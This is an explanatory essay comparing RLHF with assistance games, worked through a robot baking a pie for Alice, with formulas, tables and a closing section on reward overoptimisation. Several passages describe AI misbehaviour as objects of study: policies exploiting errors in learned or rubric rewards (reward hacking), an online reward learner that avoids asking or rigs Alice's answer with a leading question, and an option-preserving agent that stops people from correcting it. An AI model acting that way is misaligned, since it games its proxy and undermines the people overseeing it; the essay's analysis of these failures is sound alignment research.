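# Learning a reward and then optimising it, or inferring goals jointly in an assistance game: where each approach fails

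## The two methods and the terms they share

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and the assistance game are two ways of getting an AI system to act on what people want when nobody can write those wants down in full. In RLHF, developers collect human judgements of a system's outputs, train a model to predict those judgements, and then train the system to score well on the predictions. This is a standard step in turning a raw language model into a chatbot. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and are scored against the same goal, but only the person knows what the goal is. The assistant has to infer it from the person's behaviour while already helping. Until recently researchers had built such games only in very small simulated worlds.

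Both methods address a problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Someone has to supply that reward, and rewards that people write by hand tend to go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, gave the general reason on the podcast TalkRL. A learning algorithm treats the reward as a specification of the best behaviour in every possible situation, and no designer has thought through every situation.

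### A pie for Alice

In that interview, Shah gives the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She would like apple, blueberry or cherry, and the robot has no information about which. The *state* is whatever matters about the kitchen at a given moment, such as whether there is a crust or whether there are cherries in the fridge, and an *action* is something the robot can do next. A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome, say 1 for a pie with Alice's filling and 0 for any other. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come.

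If Alice had pinned a note to the fridge, the robot would face an ordinary planning problem. Without the note, it has to carry a *belief*, a probability for each filling, perhaps starting at a third each. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker acts over time and cannot see part of the state. Here the robot can see the flour and the oven, and the hidden part is a fact about Alice.

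Watching Alice can improve the belief, but only with some assumption about how her wishes show in her conduct. That assumption is the *human model*. A very common one is *Boltzmann rationality*, on which people mostly do the better thing, sometimes slip, and slip less often when the slip would cost them more. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, write it for a person working alone as

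$$\pi^H(a \mid s;\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta)\big)$$

where θ stands for the person's goal (here, the filling), $Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the total reward that someone with that goal can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and β measures how reliably the person picks well. At β = 0 the person acts at random. As β grows, the probability gathers on the best actions.

As an invented example, suppose Alice goes to the fridge for fruit, fetching the fruit she wants is worth 1 to her and any other fruit 0, and β is 2. Someone who wants apple then fetches apples with probability $e^2/(e^2+2)$, about 0.79, and someone who wants blueberry or cherry fetches apples with probability 0.11. If Alice comes back with apples, Bayes' rule raises the robot's belief that she wants apple from a third to 0.79. A second, independent trip with the same result raises it to 0.96. If the robot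 had assumed β = 0, neither trip would have changed its belief.

### RLHF in three steps

A language model is also a policy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) define the state as the text so far, an action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the next state as the text with that token added at the end. Only the reward function is missing, since nothing in a conversation corresponds to winning a game, so RLHF uses a reward learned from people.

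Christiano and colleagues published the influential early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, in which people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour. In their 2022 work on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues built the pipeline for language models that others then copied. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the pipeline's current form. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written answers. The resulting model already follows instructions, and it serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for the later steps.

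The first step is to collect comparisons. Annotators see a prompt $x$ with two responses and choose the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. Each choice gives a record $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of the prompt, the winner and the loser.

In the second step developers fit a *reward model* $r(x,y)$, which gives a score to any response. To get from choices to scores they need a human model, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons:

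$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With equal scores the annotator tosses a coin. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with two actions to choose from and β set to 1, so the two methods begin from much the same idea of how people err. Fitting means finding the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable:

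$$\hat r=\arg\max_r\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

$r$ is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. The formula uses only differences between scores, so comparisons can't determine the scores' overall level. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would fit the data equally well. The formula also assumes that one reward function lies behind everyone's choices. Some researchers relax this assumption slightly by giving each annotator a separate β, so that careful annotators count for more, but they keep the single $r$.

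The third step trains the policy against the fitted reward model:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\hat r(x,y)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here ρ is the distribution of prompts. The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and λ sets how strongly this is penalised. The penalty is included because the reward model is imperfect, especially on responses unlike those that annotators compared.

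This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for $\hat r$ and put the result back into the objective, which becomes $\lambda\log Z(x)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals $\pi^*$.

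So the optimum is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted by score. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference policy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the reward model scores the rarer one 2 points higher. The rarer response's probability rises to 45% with λ = 1, 86% with λ = 0.5, and nearly 100% with λ = 0.1. A response that the reference policy would never produce stays at zero whatever its score. A response that the reward model overrates by 2 points gains exactly as much as one that is truly 2 points better would, and this leads to overoptimisation.

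Large models have too many possible responses for anyone to compute $Z(x)$, so developers approximate the optimum by reinforcement learning, for years mostly with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the closed form instead. The reward equals λ times the log-ratio of the two policies plus a term that cancels in any comparison, so developers can substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues point out that DPO still assumes that a single hidden score underlies people's choices and that the Bradley-Terry formula links scores to choices.

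### What supplies the reward in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. Developers often have an AI judge do the comparing, which is far cheaper than paying annotators. For mathematics and code they can often do without a judge of any kind, because a program can check the answer or run the tests. For open-ended tasks, many have turned to rubrics. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, describe the usual scheme: each prompt comes with a list of criteria, each criterion $c_j$ has a weight $w_j$, and an AI judge $V$ returns 1 or 0 for each. The reward is

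$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,V(x,y,c_j)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 3 for asking about other medicines, and take off 4 for a wrong dose. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance but gives a wrong dose and doesn't ask about other medicines scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

According to the technical report on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the developers use simple rules and test cases where answers are easy to verify. For other tasks, they have replaced the conventional reward model, which gives a single score, with the model in training itself, which grades responses against rubrics. They also train its judging by reinforcement learning, with only a small set of human annotations. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*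 (2026) cites this report and one from Xiaomi as a sign that mixtures of rubrics, generative judges and programmatic checks now matter in large-scale training.

A laboratory that uses an AI judge with a rubric is still using the first method, because the judge is a learned estimate of what people would want and the policy trains against that estimate. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the typical objective for rubric scores as the RLHF objective with a different $r$, including the KL penalty. Plesner and colleagues place at the top of their scheme an "oracle" that is always right about whether a response meets a criterion, but they call it unattainable and say that human annotators and AI judges only approximate it. Even with a faultless judge, the rubric may omit something that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement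 Learning* (2026) describes rubric rewards as proxies and explains that training pushes the policy to pass the rubric as the training-time judge applies it.

When answers can be checked with tests written by a programmer, there is no reward model to fit, and only the optimising half of the pipeline remains. Tests cover a narrow part of what people care about in an answer, so Liu and colleagues see them as a complement to RLHF. Some training also omits the KL penalty. Plesner and colleagues used effectively none, so the closed form above no longer describes the optimum, which is to produce the highest-scoring response every time.

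### The assistance game

The second method puts the person inside the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as a tuple

$$\mathcal G=\big\langle S,\;\{A^H,A^R\},\;T,\;\{\Theta,R\},\;P_0,\;\gamma\big\rangle$$

with H for the human and R for the robot, or assistant.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Alice's kitchen |
|---|---|---|
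| $S$ | states of the world | ingredients, crust, oven |
| $A^H$, $A^R$ | actions open to the person and to the assistant | fetching fruit; rolling dough |
| $T$ | probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | dough in a hot oven turns into crust |
| $\Theta$ | possible reward parameters θ | apple, blueberry, cherry |
| $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ | the reward function both players share | 1 for the filling θ names |
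| $P_0$ | prior over the first state and θ | a third for each filling |
| $\gamma$ | discount factor | a pie tonight beats a pie tomorrow |

Play begins with a draw of the first state and θ from $P_0$. The person sees θ and the assistant does not, though both know the prior. From then on both see the state and each other's actions. In the 2016 definition the players choose at the same moment. In the version of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac the person moves first in each round, and the assistant sees the move before it answers. A pair of policies earns the joint return

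$$J(\pi^H,\pi^R)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

The assistant's policy can depend on the whole history of states and actions but not on the reward, which would reveal information about θ. The assistant instead learns about θ from the person's behaviour. After each human action, it multiplies its belief in each θ by the probability that a person with that θ would have taken that action, then rescales the results to sum to one. That probability comes from the human model, so a different model would lead the assistant to a different conclusion from the same action.

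In an assistance game, the robot and the person share the person's reward. If the robot sees that Alice wants coffee in the morning, it has a reason to make her some, whereas a robot that simply adopted the goals it observed would want coffee itself. The shared reward also gives both players a reason to communicate. If Alice can stop the robot from making the wrong pie by holding up a cherry, both players get a higher return, so nobody has to add a bonus for teaching or asking.

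The idea has two starting points. In 2014 Fern and colleagues described a decision problem in which the goal of the person the assistant is helping is a hidden part of the state. They treated the person as part of the environment, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second decision-maker with a reason to behave informatively. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were also responding to a plan that people were discussing at the time. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, outlines that plan, which was to infer the reward function behind a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet (a step called *inverse reinforcement learning*), and then train an AI to maximise it. Like RLHF, the plan learns a reward first and optimises it afterwards, but it learns from behaviour instead of comparisons.

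### Two meanings of "solving" the game

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac take solving an assistance game to mean finding the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest joint return. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues caution that this pair represents what the two players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned θ. People who buy a household robot have not coordinated with it beforehand.

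The other meaning is to fix a human model $\pi^H$, built from theory or data, and look for the assistant policy that earns the most reward when paired with it. This policy is called a *best response*. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to train an assistant for Minecraft. Fixing the human model turns the two-player game into a single-player POMDP. The resulting policy is optimal for that model, and how well it works with a real person depends on how good the model is.

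A small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how the two meanings differ. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and only the person knows its value. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose every θ is equally likely, and the robot's human model is someone who makes whatever is worth most in the first round, as though no robot existed. Such a person makes two paperclips whenever θ is above one half. On seeing two paperclips, the robot can conclude only that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, so its best response to this human model is to make 90 paperclips. If θ is really 0.52, that output is worth 46.8, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. A person who foresaw this would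 make one paperclip and one staple. This is worth 0.04 less in the first round, but the robot takes a mixed pair as a sign that θ is one half and makes 50 of each. Making the mixed pair gives a higher total for every θ between one half and 51/92, about 0.554, and for the mirror-image range below one half. So a robot can respond perfectly to its human model while the two policies together fall short of the best pair, because the human's policy ignores the robot.

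### How a system is trained, and what the trained system does

In the TalkRL interview, Shah also distinguished between how developers train a system and what the system does once it runs. Much of the argument between the two methods depends on this distinction. RLHF, as developers usually describe it, is a way of training a system.

Shah distinguishes two designs, reward learning and assistance. In reward learning, one module estimates what the person wants and another acts on that estimate. The estimate may be a probability distribution over reward functions, so a system that is uncertain about the reward could have either design. In assistance, a single module does both jobs. It treats the person as part of its environment, with behaviour that depends on an unknown parameter θ, and it gathers information about θ when that will help it act better later. Training on human feedback can produce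 either kind of system.

If annotators prefer a clarifying question whenever a request is ambiguous, standard RLHF can train a chatbot to ask one, take in the answer and then help. The chatbot would then behave like a player in an assistance game, although nobody had solved one. Laidlaw and colleagues expect RLHF to discourage clarifying questions instead, because annotators rate single responses and seldom rate a question as highly as a confident answer. Their claim is about a training incentive, and only observing RLHF-trained models can show whether any of them ask good questions.

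The assistance game also separates the information available to the training algorithm from what the assistant can observe during a game. Laidlaw and colleagues train their Minecraft assistant by reinforcement learning over many simulated games, each with its own hidden building plan, and the training algorithm has access to the true reward throughout. The assistant sees neither the plan nor the reward, so it has to infer the plan from the player's moves. In the standard RLHF pipeline, by contrast, annotators' choices shape the reward model before policy training begins, and one reward model serves every later user. The chatbot then infers a particular user's aims from the conversation, using habits it learned in training.

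## What is lost when learning the goal and acting on it are separated

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) identifies what a system loses when it finishes learning before it starts to act. Shah also went through the argument on TalkRL. Mathematically, reward learning is the same problem as an assistance game with two extra restrictions, and the benefits of assistance come from lifting those restrictions.

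### Reward learning as a restricted game

In Shah's reward-learning design, one module finishes estimating the reward before the control module starts to act. The control module then takes the actions with the highest expected reward under that estimate. The system can no longer ask questions at this stage, and nothing that happens changes the estimate.

Shah and colleagues showed that an assistance game with two restrictions is equivalent to reward learning, so solving one solves the other. The first restriction is that the game is *communicative*, which Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, take to mean that the person's actions carry information but do not affect what happens next in the world. The second is that the game has two phases. In the first phase, the assistant asks and the person answers; in the second, the assistant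 acts and the person does nothing.

Every plan in the restricted game is also a legal plan in the full game, so the best plan in the full game earns at least as much as the best plan in the restricted one. No experiment is needed to establish this, but the comparison assumes that both systems have the same correct model of the human and find their best plan. Shah acknowledged this on the podcast. The paper examines whether the optimal agent for its mathematical model is the one people would want, and leaves aside how to build that agent.

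Under the restrictions, the robot in Alice's kitchen must ask any questions before it touches the flour. Alice may answer them but may not fetch fruit.

Within the second phase, the robot loses nothing by being simple-minded. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already studied a two-phase game, with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase in which the robot works alone. They proved that a robot in deployment can replace its whole belief with the average θ. With no more evidence coming, the robot has to follow the same policy π whatever θ is, so it can average the rewards before it plans:

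$$\mathbb E_{\theta}\,\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big]=\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\bar R(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad \bar R(s,a)=\mathbb E_\theta\big[R(s,a;\theta)\big]$$

In the example of paperclips and staples, suppose the person makes two staples whenever θ is below a third. A robot that sees two staples then does best by acting as though θ were exactly one sixth.

The average reward function is no longer enough to choose the best action once the robot can get more evidence. Suppose Alice gets a reward of 10 from the right pie and nothing from any other, and the robot thinks the right pie is apple with probability 0.5, blueberry with 0.3 and cherry with 0.2. The average rewards of the three pies are then 5, 3 and 2. A second customer, Bob, is known to get exactly those rewards from the same pies. The average reward function is the same for both customers, but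 asking Bob which pie he wants wastes his time, while asking Alice can raise the expected reward from 5 to 10. A reward model that returns a single score per response leaves out this difference.

### A plan that depends on an answer still to come

In Shah's version of the story, Alice is at the office and the robot can't reach her, but the crust is the same for all three pies. Suppose a question annoys her enough to lower her utility by 1, and a late dinner lowers it by 3.

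A robot that has to finish learning before it acts has two options. It can bake an apple pie now, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 = 5, or wait until Alice gets home, ask her which pie she wants, and bake it late, for a reward of 10 − 1 − 3 = 6. A robot in the full assistance game makes the crust while Alice is out, asks her when she comes in, and then adds the right filling, for a reward of 10 − 1 = 9.

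This last plan contains a step that the robot can't yet fill in ("put in whatever she says"). The robot can still evaluate the plan because it can predict that she will answer and that it will be able to use her answer. Shah argues that the control module normally does the planning while the learning module predicts what the robot will learn about θ, so if the two are kept separate, neither can form such a plan.

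The size of the loss depends on the details. Write $V$ for the value of the right pie, $p$ for the chance of the likeliest filling, $c$ for the cost of asking and $\ell$ for the cost of waiting. If asking is worthwhile at all, the freedom to act first and ask later is worth

$$\min\big\{\,\ell,\;(1-p)V-c\,\big\}$$

which here is the smaller of 3 and 4. If Alice is already at home, $\ell$ is zero and the two designs do equally well. If the robot is 95% sure of apple, no question is worth its cost and they also do equally well. So the separation costs most when the robot is quite unsure, the answer comes late, and there is useful work to do in the meantime.

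### Questions that bear on a decision

Both designs can choose which questions to ask, called *active learning*, but they use different criteria. Shah imagines a household robot that has just booted up and is trying to learn θ. It asks Alice when she likes to eat dinner, which is reasonable. Later it asks what colour she would paint her house, and then where she would prefer to hide if aliens came from Mars. All three questions are about her reward function. A person wouldn't ask the last one because Martians are unlikely to come, but a module that only estimates θ doesn't predict what will happen in the household.

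For a robot that plans and learns together, a question is worth what it adds to the decisions that follow:

$$\mathbb E_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb E\big[R(a)\mid\text{answer}\big]\Big]-\max_a\,\mathbb E\big[R(a)\big]-c$$

The net value of asking about the filling is 10 − 5 − 1 = 4, and the net value of asking about the colour of a house that nobody is going to paint is −1. A learner that chose questions only to reduce its uncertainty would rank the two the other way round. If eight colours are equally likely, learning the colour removes 3 bits of uncertainty, while learning the filling removes about 1.5.

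By planning, the robot can also work out when to ask. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Alice will have the house painted, that knowing her colour would then be worth 5 more than guessing, and that asking subtracts 1 from the payoff. Asking today is worth 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5. Asking only if the painters are booked is worth 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4. Waiting to ask is never worse, provided that Alice will be around to answer. If she will be abroad when the painters come, the robot has to decide now whether to ask, and should do so if the chance of painting is above 20%.

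People who give feedback in advance have a similar problem. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, point out that developers often define rewards and collect demonstrations before training begins, when the person knows least about what information would help the agent. Alice could fill in a long questionnaire when the robot arrives and still leave out something it later needs to know.

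Part of this is easy to fix without merging learning and acting. A developer can give the reward learner a list of the decisions the robot will probably face and have it score questions by the formula above. The learner would then stop asking about Martians, but it would still have to ask everything up front, including questions about jobs that may never come up.

### Learning from what Alice does

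The robot can also learn what Alice wants by watching her, without asking questions. In another of Shah's examples, the robot starts by putting the dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is obviously useful. Meanwhile, Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie. The robot notices and gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

A reward learner can also learn from behaviour, but it can't act on what it learns until a later episode. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that a person first demonstrates the entire task, usually by operating the robot remotely, and that the robot then does the task alone. Such a robot could watch Alice bake a whole cake and help with the next one, but by then she may want something else. In the full assistance game, the robot watches and helps within the same episode.

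We can estimate how much this is worth with the Boltzmann model from Alice's earlier trips to the fridge. Suppose she is at home, the chances are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and she comes back from the fridge with cherries. With β = 2, someone who wants cherry brings back cherries 79% of the time, and anyone else does so 11% of the time. The robot's belief in cherry therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.65. Starting a cherry pie would now be worth 6.5, but asking is still worth 9, so the robot should ask. If a second, independent trip also produces cherries, the belief reaches 0.93. Starting a cherry pie is then worth 9.3, which is more than asking, so the robot should start it without asking.

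The robot decides whether to ask without a built-in rule, by comparing watching, which has no penalty, with asking, which has a penalty of 1. The comparison is only as accurate as the assumption about how Alice picks fruit. If the robot overestimates her reliability, it will stop asking too soon.

When a robot learns from a person's ordinary actions, those actions both advance the task and give evidence of the person's goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats the tension between being informative and being useful as the core of the problem. For example, Alice might fetch the cherries before she needs them so that the robot sees them. The two-phase game removes this trade-off because moves in the first phase serve only to inform and moves in the second serve only to complete the task. This makes the restricted problem simpler but also less rich.

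### Relearning after each step

Shah and colleagues argue that alternating between learning a reward and acting on it doesn't solve the problem. They call this *interactive reward learning*, and on the podcast Shah gave the example of ten steps of reward learning, then ten of control, and so on. They included it in the paper because people kept suggesting it. Developers who collect fresh comparisons for each new version of a language model alternate in much the same way.

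In the kitchen described so far, relearning would do fairly well. The robot would make a crust because every pie needs one, and it would find out which filling to use in the next round of learning. It would get 9, but more or less by luck, and it would do worse if the early step mattered.

Suppose there are two crusts. A sweet crust suits only apple, and an apple pie made with it is worth 10. A neutral crust suits all three fillings, and the right pie made with it is worth 8. Alice is out, and the robot has to choose a crust now.

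The control module chooses as if its current belief will never change. It expects a reward of 0.5 × 10 = 5 from the sweet crust with apple. With the neutral crust, its best guess is still apple, for 0.5 × 8 = 4, so it picks the sweet crust. When Alice comes home and the learning module runs, half the time it finds out that she wanted something else, and by then it is too late to change anything. If the learning module asks its question on schedule, the robot's average reward drops to 4, because asking subtracts 1 and the answer changes nothing.

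A robot that plans to ask Alice predicts that the neutral crust will lead to the right pie whatever she says, for a net reward of 8 − 1 = 7.

| Plan | One crust fits all | Sweet or neutral crust |
|---|---|---|
| Guess apple and bake | 5 | 5 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then bake | 6 | 5 |
| Make a sweet crust, then ask | not available | 4 |
| Make a crust that suits every filling, then ask | 9 | 7 |

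The example works for a range of values. The planner prefers the neutral crust if the right pie made with it is worth more than 6, but the relearner prefers it only if that pie is worth more than 10. If the pie is worth between 6 and 10, the relearner makes the wrong crust.

The loss depends a good deal on whether the robot can undo its choice. If it can throw the sweet crust away and make a neutral one, with dinner late again, the relearner gets 10 half the time and 8 − 3 = 5 the other half, less 1 for the question. Its average is then 6.5, close to 7. If the penalty for being late were less than 2, starting with the sweet crust would be the better plan. Relearning is a good substitute for foresight where mistakes are easy to reverse. A software agent that builds for a day on a guess about the design before hearing what the user wanted is in the same position as a robot that has already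 made the sweet crust.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of the crust argument. In their game the assistant learns nothing about the goal until some random time $t$, when the person reveals the whole reward function. They show that the value of whatever the assistant does until then is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i)\Big]\;+\;\mathbb E\Big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathrm{POWER}(s_t,\gamma)\Big]$$

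The first term is the reward collected in the meantime, scored by the average reward function. The second term uses POWER, which measures how well the assistant could still do from its current state, averaged over all the goals it might turn out to have. The factor $1-\gamma$ puts the two terms on the same scale. In the kitchen, only the second term counts because nobody eats before Alice gets home. Ignoring discounting and the penalty for asking, that term is 8 for the neutral crust and 5 for the sweet one. The paper's examples are a taxi driver with no passenger, who does well to wait near many likely customers, and a restaurant that prepares for a range of orders before anyone sits down.

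As the expected time of the answer approaches infinity, the second term disappears and the assistant does best by maximising average reward. The relearner does this at every step, so it behaves as though Alice were never coming home.

The same paper also contains some good news for people who like their modules separate. If the person has a fixed chance $p$ of revealing the goal at each step, the assistant's best policy until then solves an ordinary planning problem with no hidden state, using the reward

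$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\mathbb E\big[R(s)\big]+p\,\mathbb E\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\big]$$

and the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best return available from state $s$ to an agent whose goal is $R$. So one can leave the optimiser alone and give it a reward that includes the value of keeping options open. The repair is limited to cases where the answer comes all at once and at a time the assistant can't influence, which excludes choosing questions and learning gradually from behaviour. Turner and colleagues also warn that maximising this kind of flexibility may be a bad idea when people share the environment, since an agent can protect its ability to pursue goals by stopping people from correcting it.

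One could instead build a relearner that knows its reward function will change, but this can fail in a different way. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) showed that an agent that learns a reward while optimising it may refuse to learn, or may deliberately push the learning in one direction. Suppose the robot currently estimates that Alice wants apple pie, and judges all plans by that estimate. If it asks her and hears "cherry", it will bake a cherry pie, which its current estimate scores at zero, so it does better by not asking. Suppose instead that it judges plans by whatever reward function it ends up with, and that pitting cherries is a chore. Then it may ask Alice, "Apple's fine, isn't it?", and take her polite yes as its new goal.

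Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have. The process is *unriggable* if the agent can't steer it towards a reward function that is easier to optimise. It is *uninfluenceable* if learning the reward consists of learning facts about the environment. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse holds when the set of possible environments is large enough.

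In theory, an assistance game has the second property, because θ is fixed before play starts and the assistant can learn about it but can't change it. If almost everyone says yes to a leading question, an assistant with an accurate model of the human learns almost nothing from a yes and gains nothing by trying to elicit one. If the model is inaccurate, this protection is much weaker.

### What a separate reward model is good for

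A separate reward model still has practical advantages that the pie example leaves out. Data is easier to collect because annotators can compare stored responses whenever it suits them and don't have to be present while the policy trains. Their answers can also be reused. If asking a question carries a penalty of 1 and the answer serves a thousand kitchens, the penalty per pie is 0.001.

This works for preferences that people share. Nearly everybody dislikes a burnt crust, and the robot should know that before it meets Alice. It doesn't work for the filling, because customers want different ones. If half of them want apple, 30% blueberry and 20% cherry, a robot with a perfect model of the population can still do no better than guess apple, for the same expected reward of 5 as before. A sensible system would learn the shared part of the reward offline and the rest while working with each customer.

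Developers can also examine a separate reward model. Before training any policy against it, they can test it on pairs of responses where they know which is better and see what it gets wrong. If the robot later bakes the wrong pie, they can check whether the error was in the reward or the planning. They can also reuse the model to train another policy or to pick the best of several drafts.

This suits how reward functions are developed in practice. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe a cycle in which a designer chooses a reward, eventually encounters a situation where it encourages the wrong behaviour, and revises it. Their method looks for such situations during development and shows them to the designer. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly. The method requires a separate reward function that someone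 can edit.

An assistant trained as a single network may not have an explicit belief about the person's goals that people can inspect. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes an early case, a variant of the assistance game in which people are still discovering their own preferences. The robot therefore needed a belief about the person's beliefs, which was too large to write down explicitly. The researchers instead trained a recurrent neural network in simulation, and it kept track of what it needed somewhere in its internal state. The network acted well in small problems, but it had no explicit belief that anyone could read.

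However, Shah's argument doesn't require a single opaque network. The planner needs the current belief and a prediction of how it is likely to change, and in principle a separate model that developers can inspect could supply both. The obstacle has been scaling assistance games up. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the few earlier experiments had around ten or fewer possible goals. According to the retrospective, the other approach had won by 2022, when fitting a reward model to human preferences and training against it had become the default. The retrospective attributes this to the assistance formalism being too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings.

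Some designs take a middle course and keep learning from people after the robot has started work. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) responds to methods that need burdensome offline retraining and feedback that is too frequent or too complicated for people to give reliably. Its robot asks a person to choose between two possible actions, and the algorithm decides what to ask and when. *ADAPT* (2025) similarly argues that household agents should plan loosely specified tasks on their own and ask about preferences the instructions leave out, such as whether to cook an omelette in butter or olive oil. Trained language models can also ask such clarifying questions. A robot that can phone Alice before it starts gets the full 9 with an ordinary two-phase design. If she doesn't answer, it has to choose a crust without her, and then it matters whether the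 robot expects to hear from her later.

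## Errors in a learned reward and what optimisation does to them

The kitchen comparison gave both designs a correct model of Alice. Real reward models contain errors because developers fit them to a limited number of human judgements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the true and the learned reward of an output the *proxy gap*. Developers may measure a small average gap on outputs like those people compared, but training then moves the policy towards other outputs, especially ones that the reward model scores too high. The learned reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, which is called *overoptimisation*.

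### One bad response in a thousand

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. One is useless, one is good, and one looks impressive but contains a dangerous mistake.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.399 | 1 | 1 |
| Impressive but dangerous | 0.001 | −5 | 3 |

The reward model is right about the first two responses and badly wrong about the third, but developers would have trouble noticing the error. If they test the model on pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy, it picks the truly better one 99.6% of the time. The dangerous third response appears in only about one in 500 draws of two responses.

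The closed-form policy from RLHF multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ and rescales. At λ = 0.5 the three products are 0.60, 2.95 and 0.40. Dividing by their sum gives the dangerous response a probability of 10%, a hundred times its reference probability.

| KL coefficient λ | Probability of the dangerous response | Expected learned reward | Expected true reward | KL from reference |
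|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.05 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 88% | 2.75 | −4.28 | 5.80 |

A little optimisation helps, because it mostly moves probability from the useless response to the good one. The true reward peaks near λ = 0.9, then collapses with further optimisation. The learned reward increases with each row of the table, so developers who watch only that number see what looks like steady progress. If the third response had been scored correctly, λ = 0.25 would have given a true reward of 0.97.

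### What a low test error guarantees

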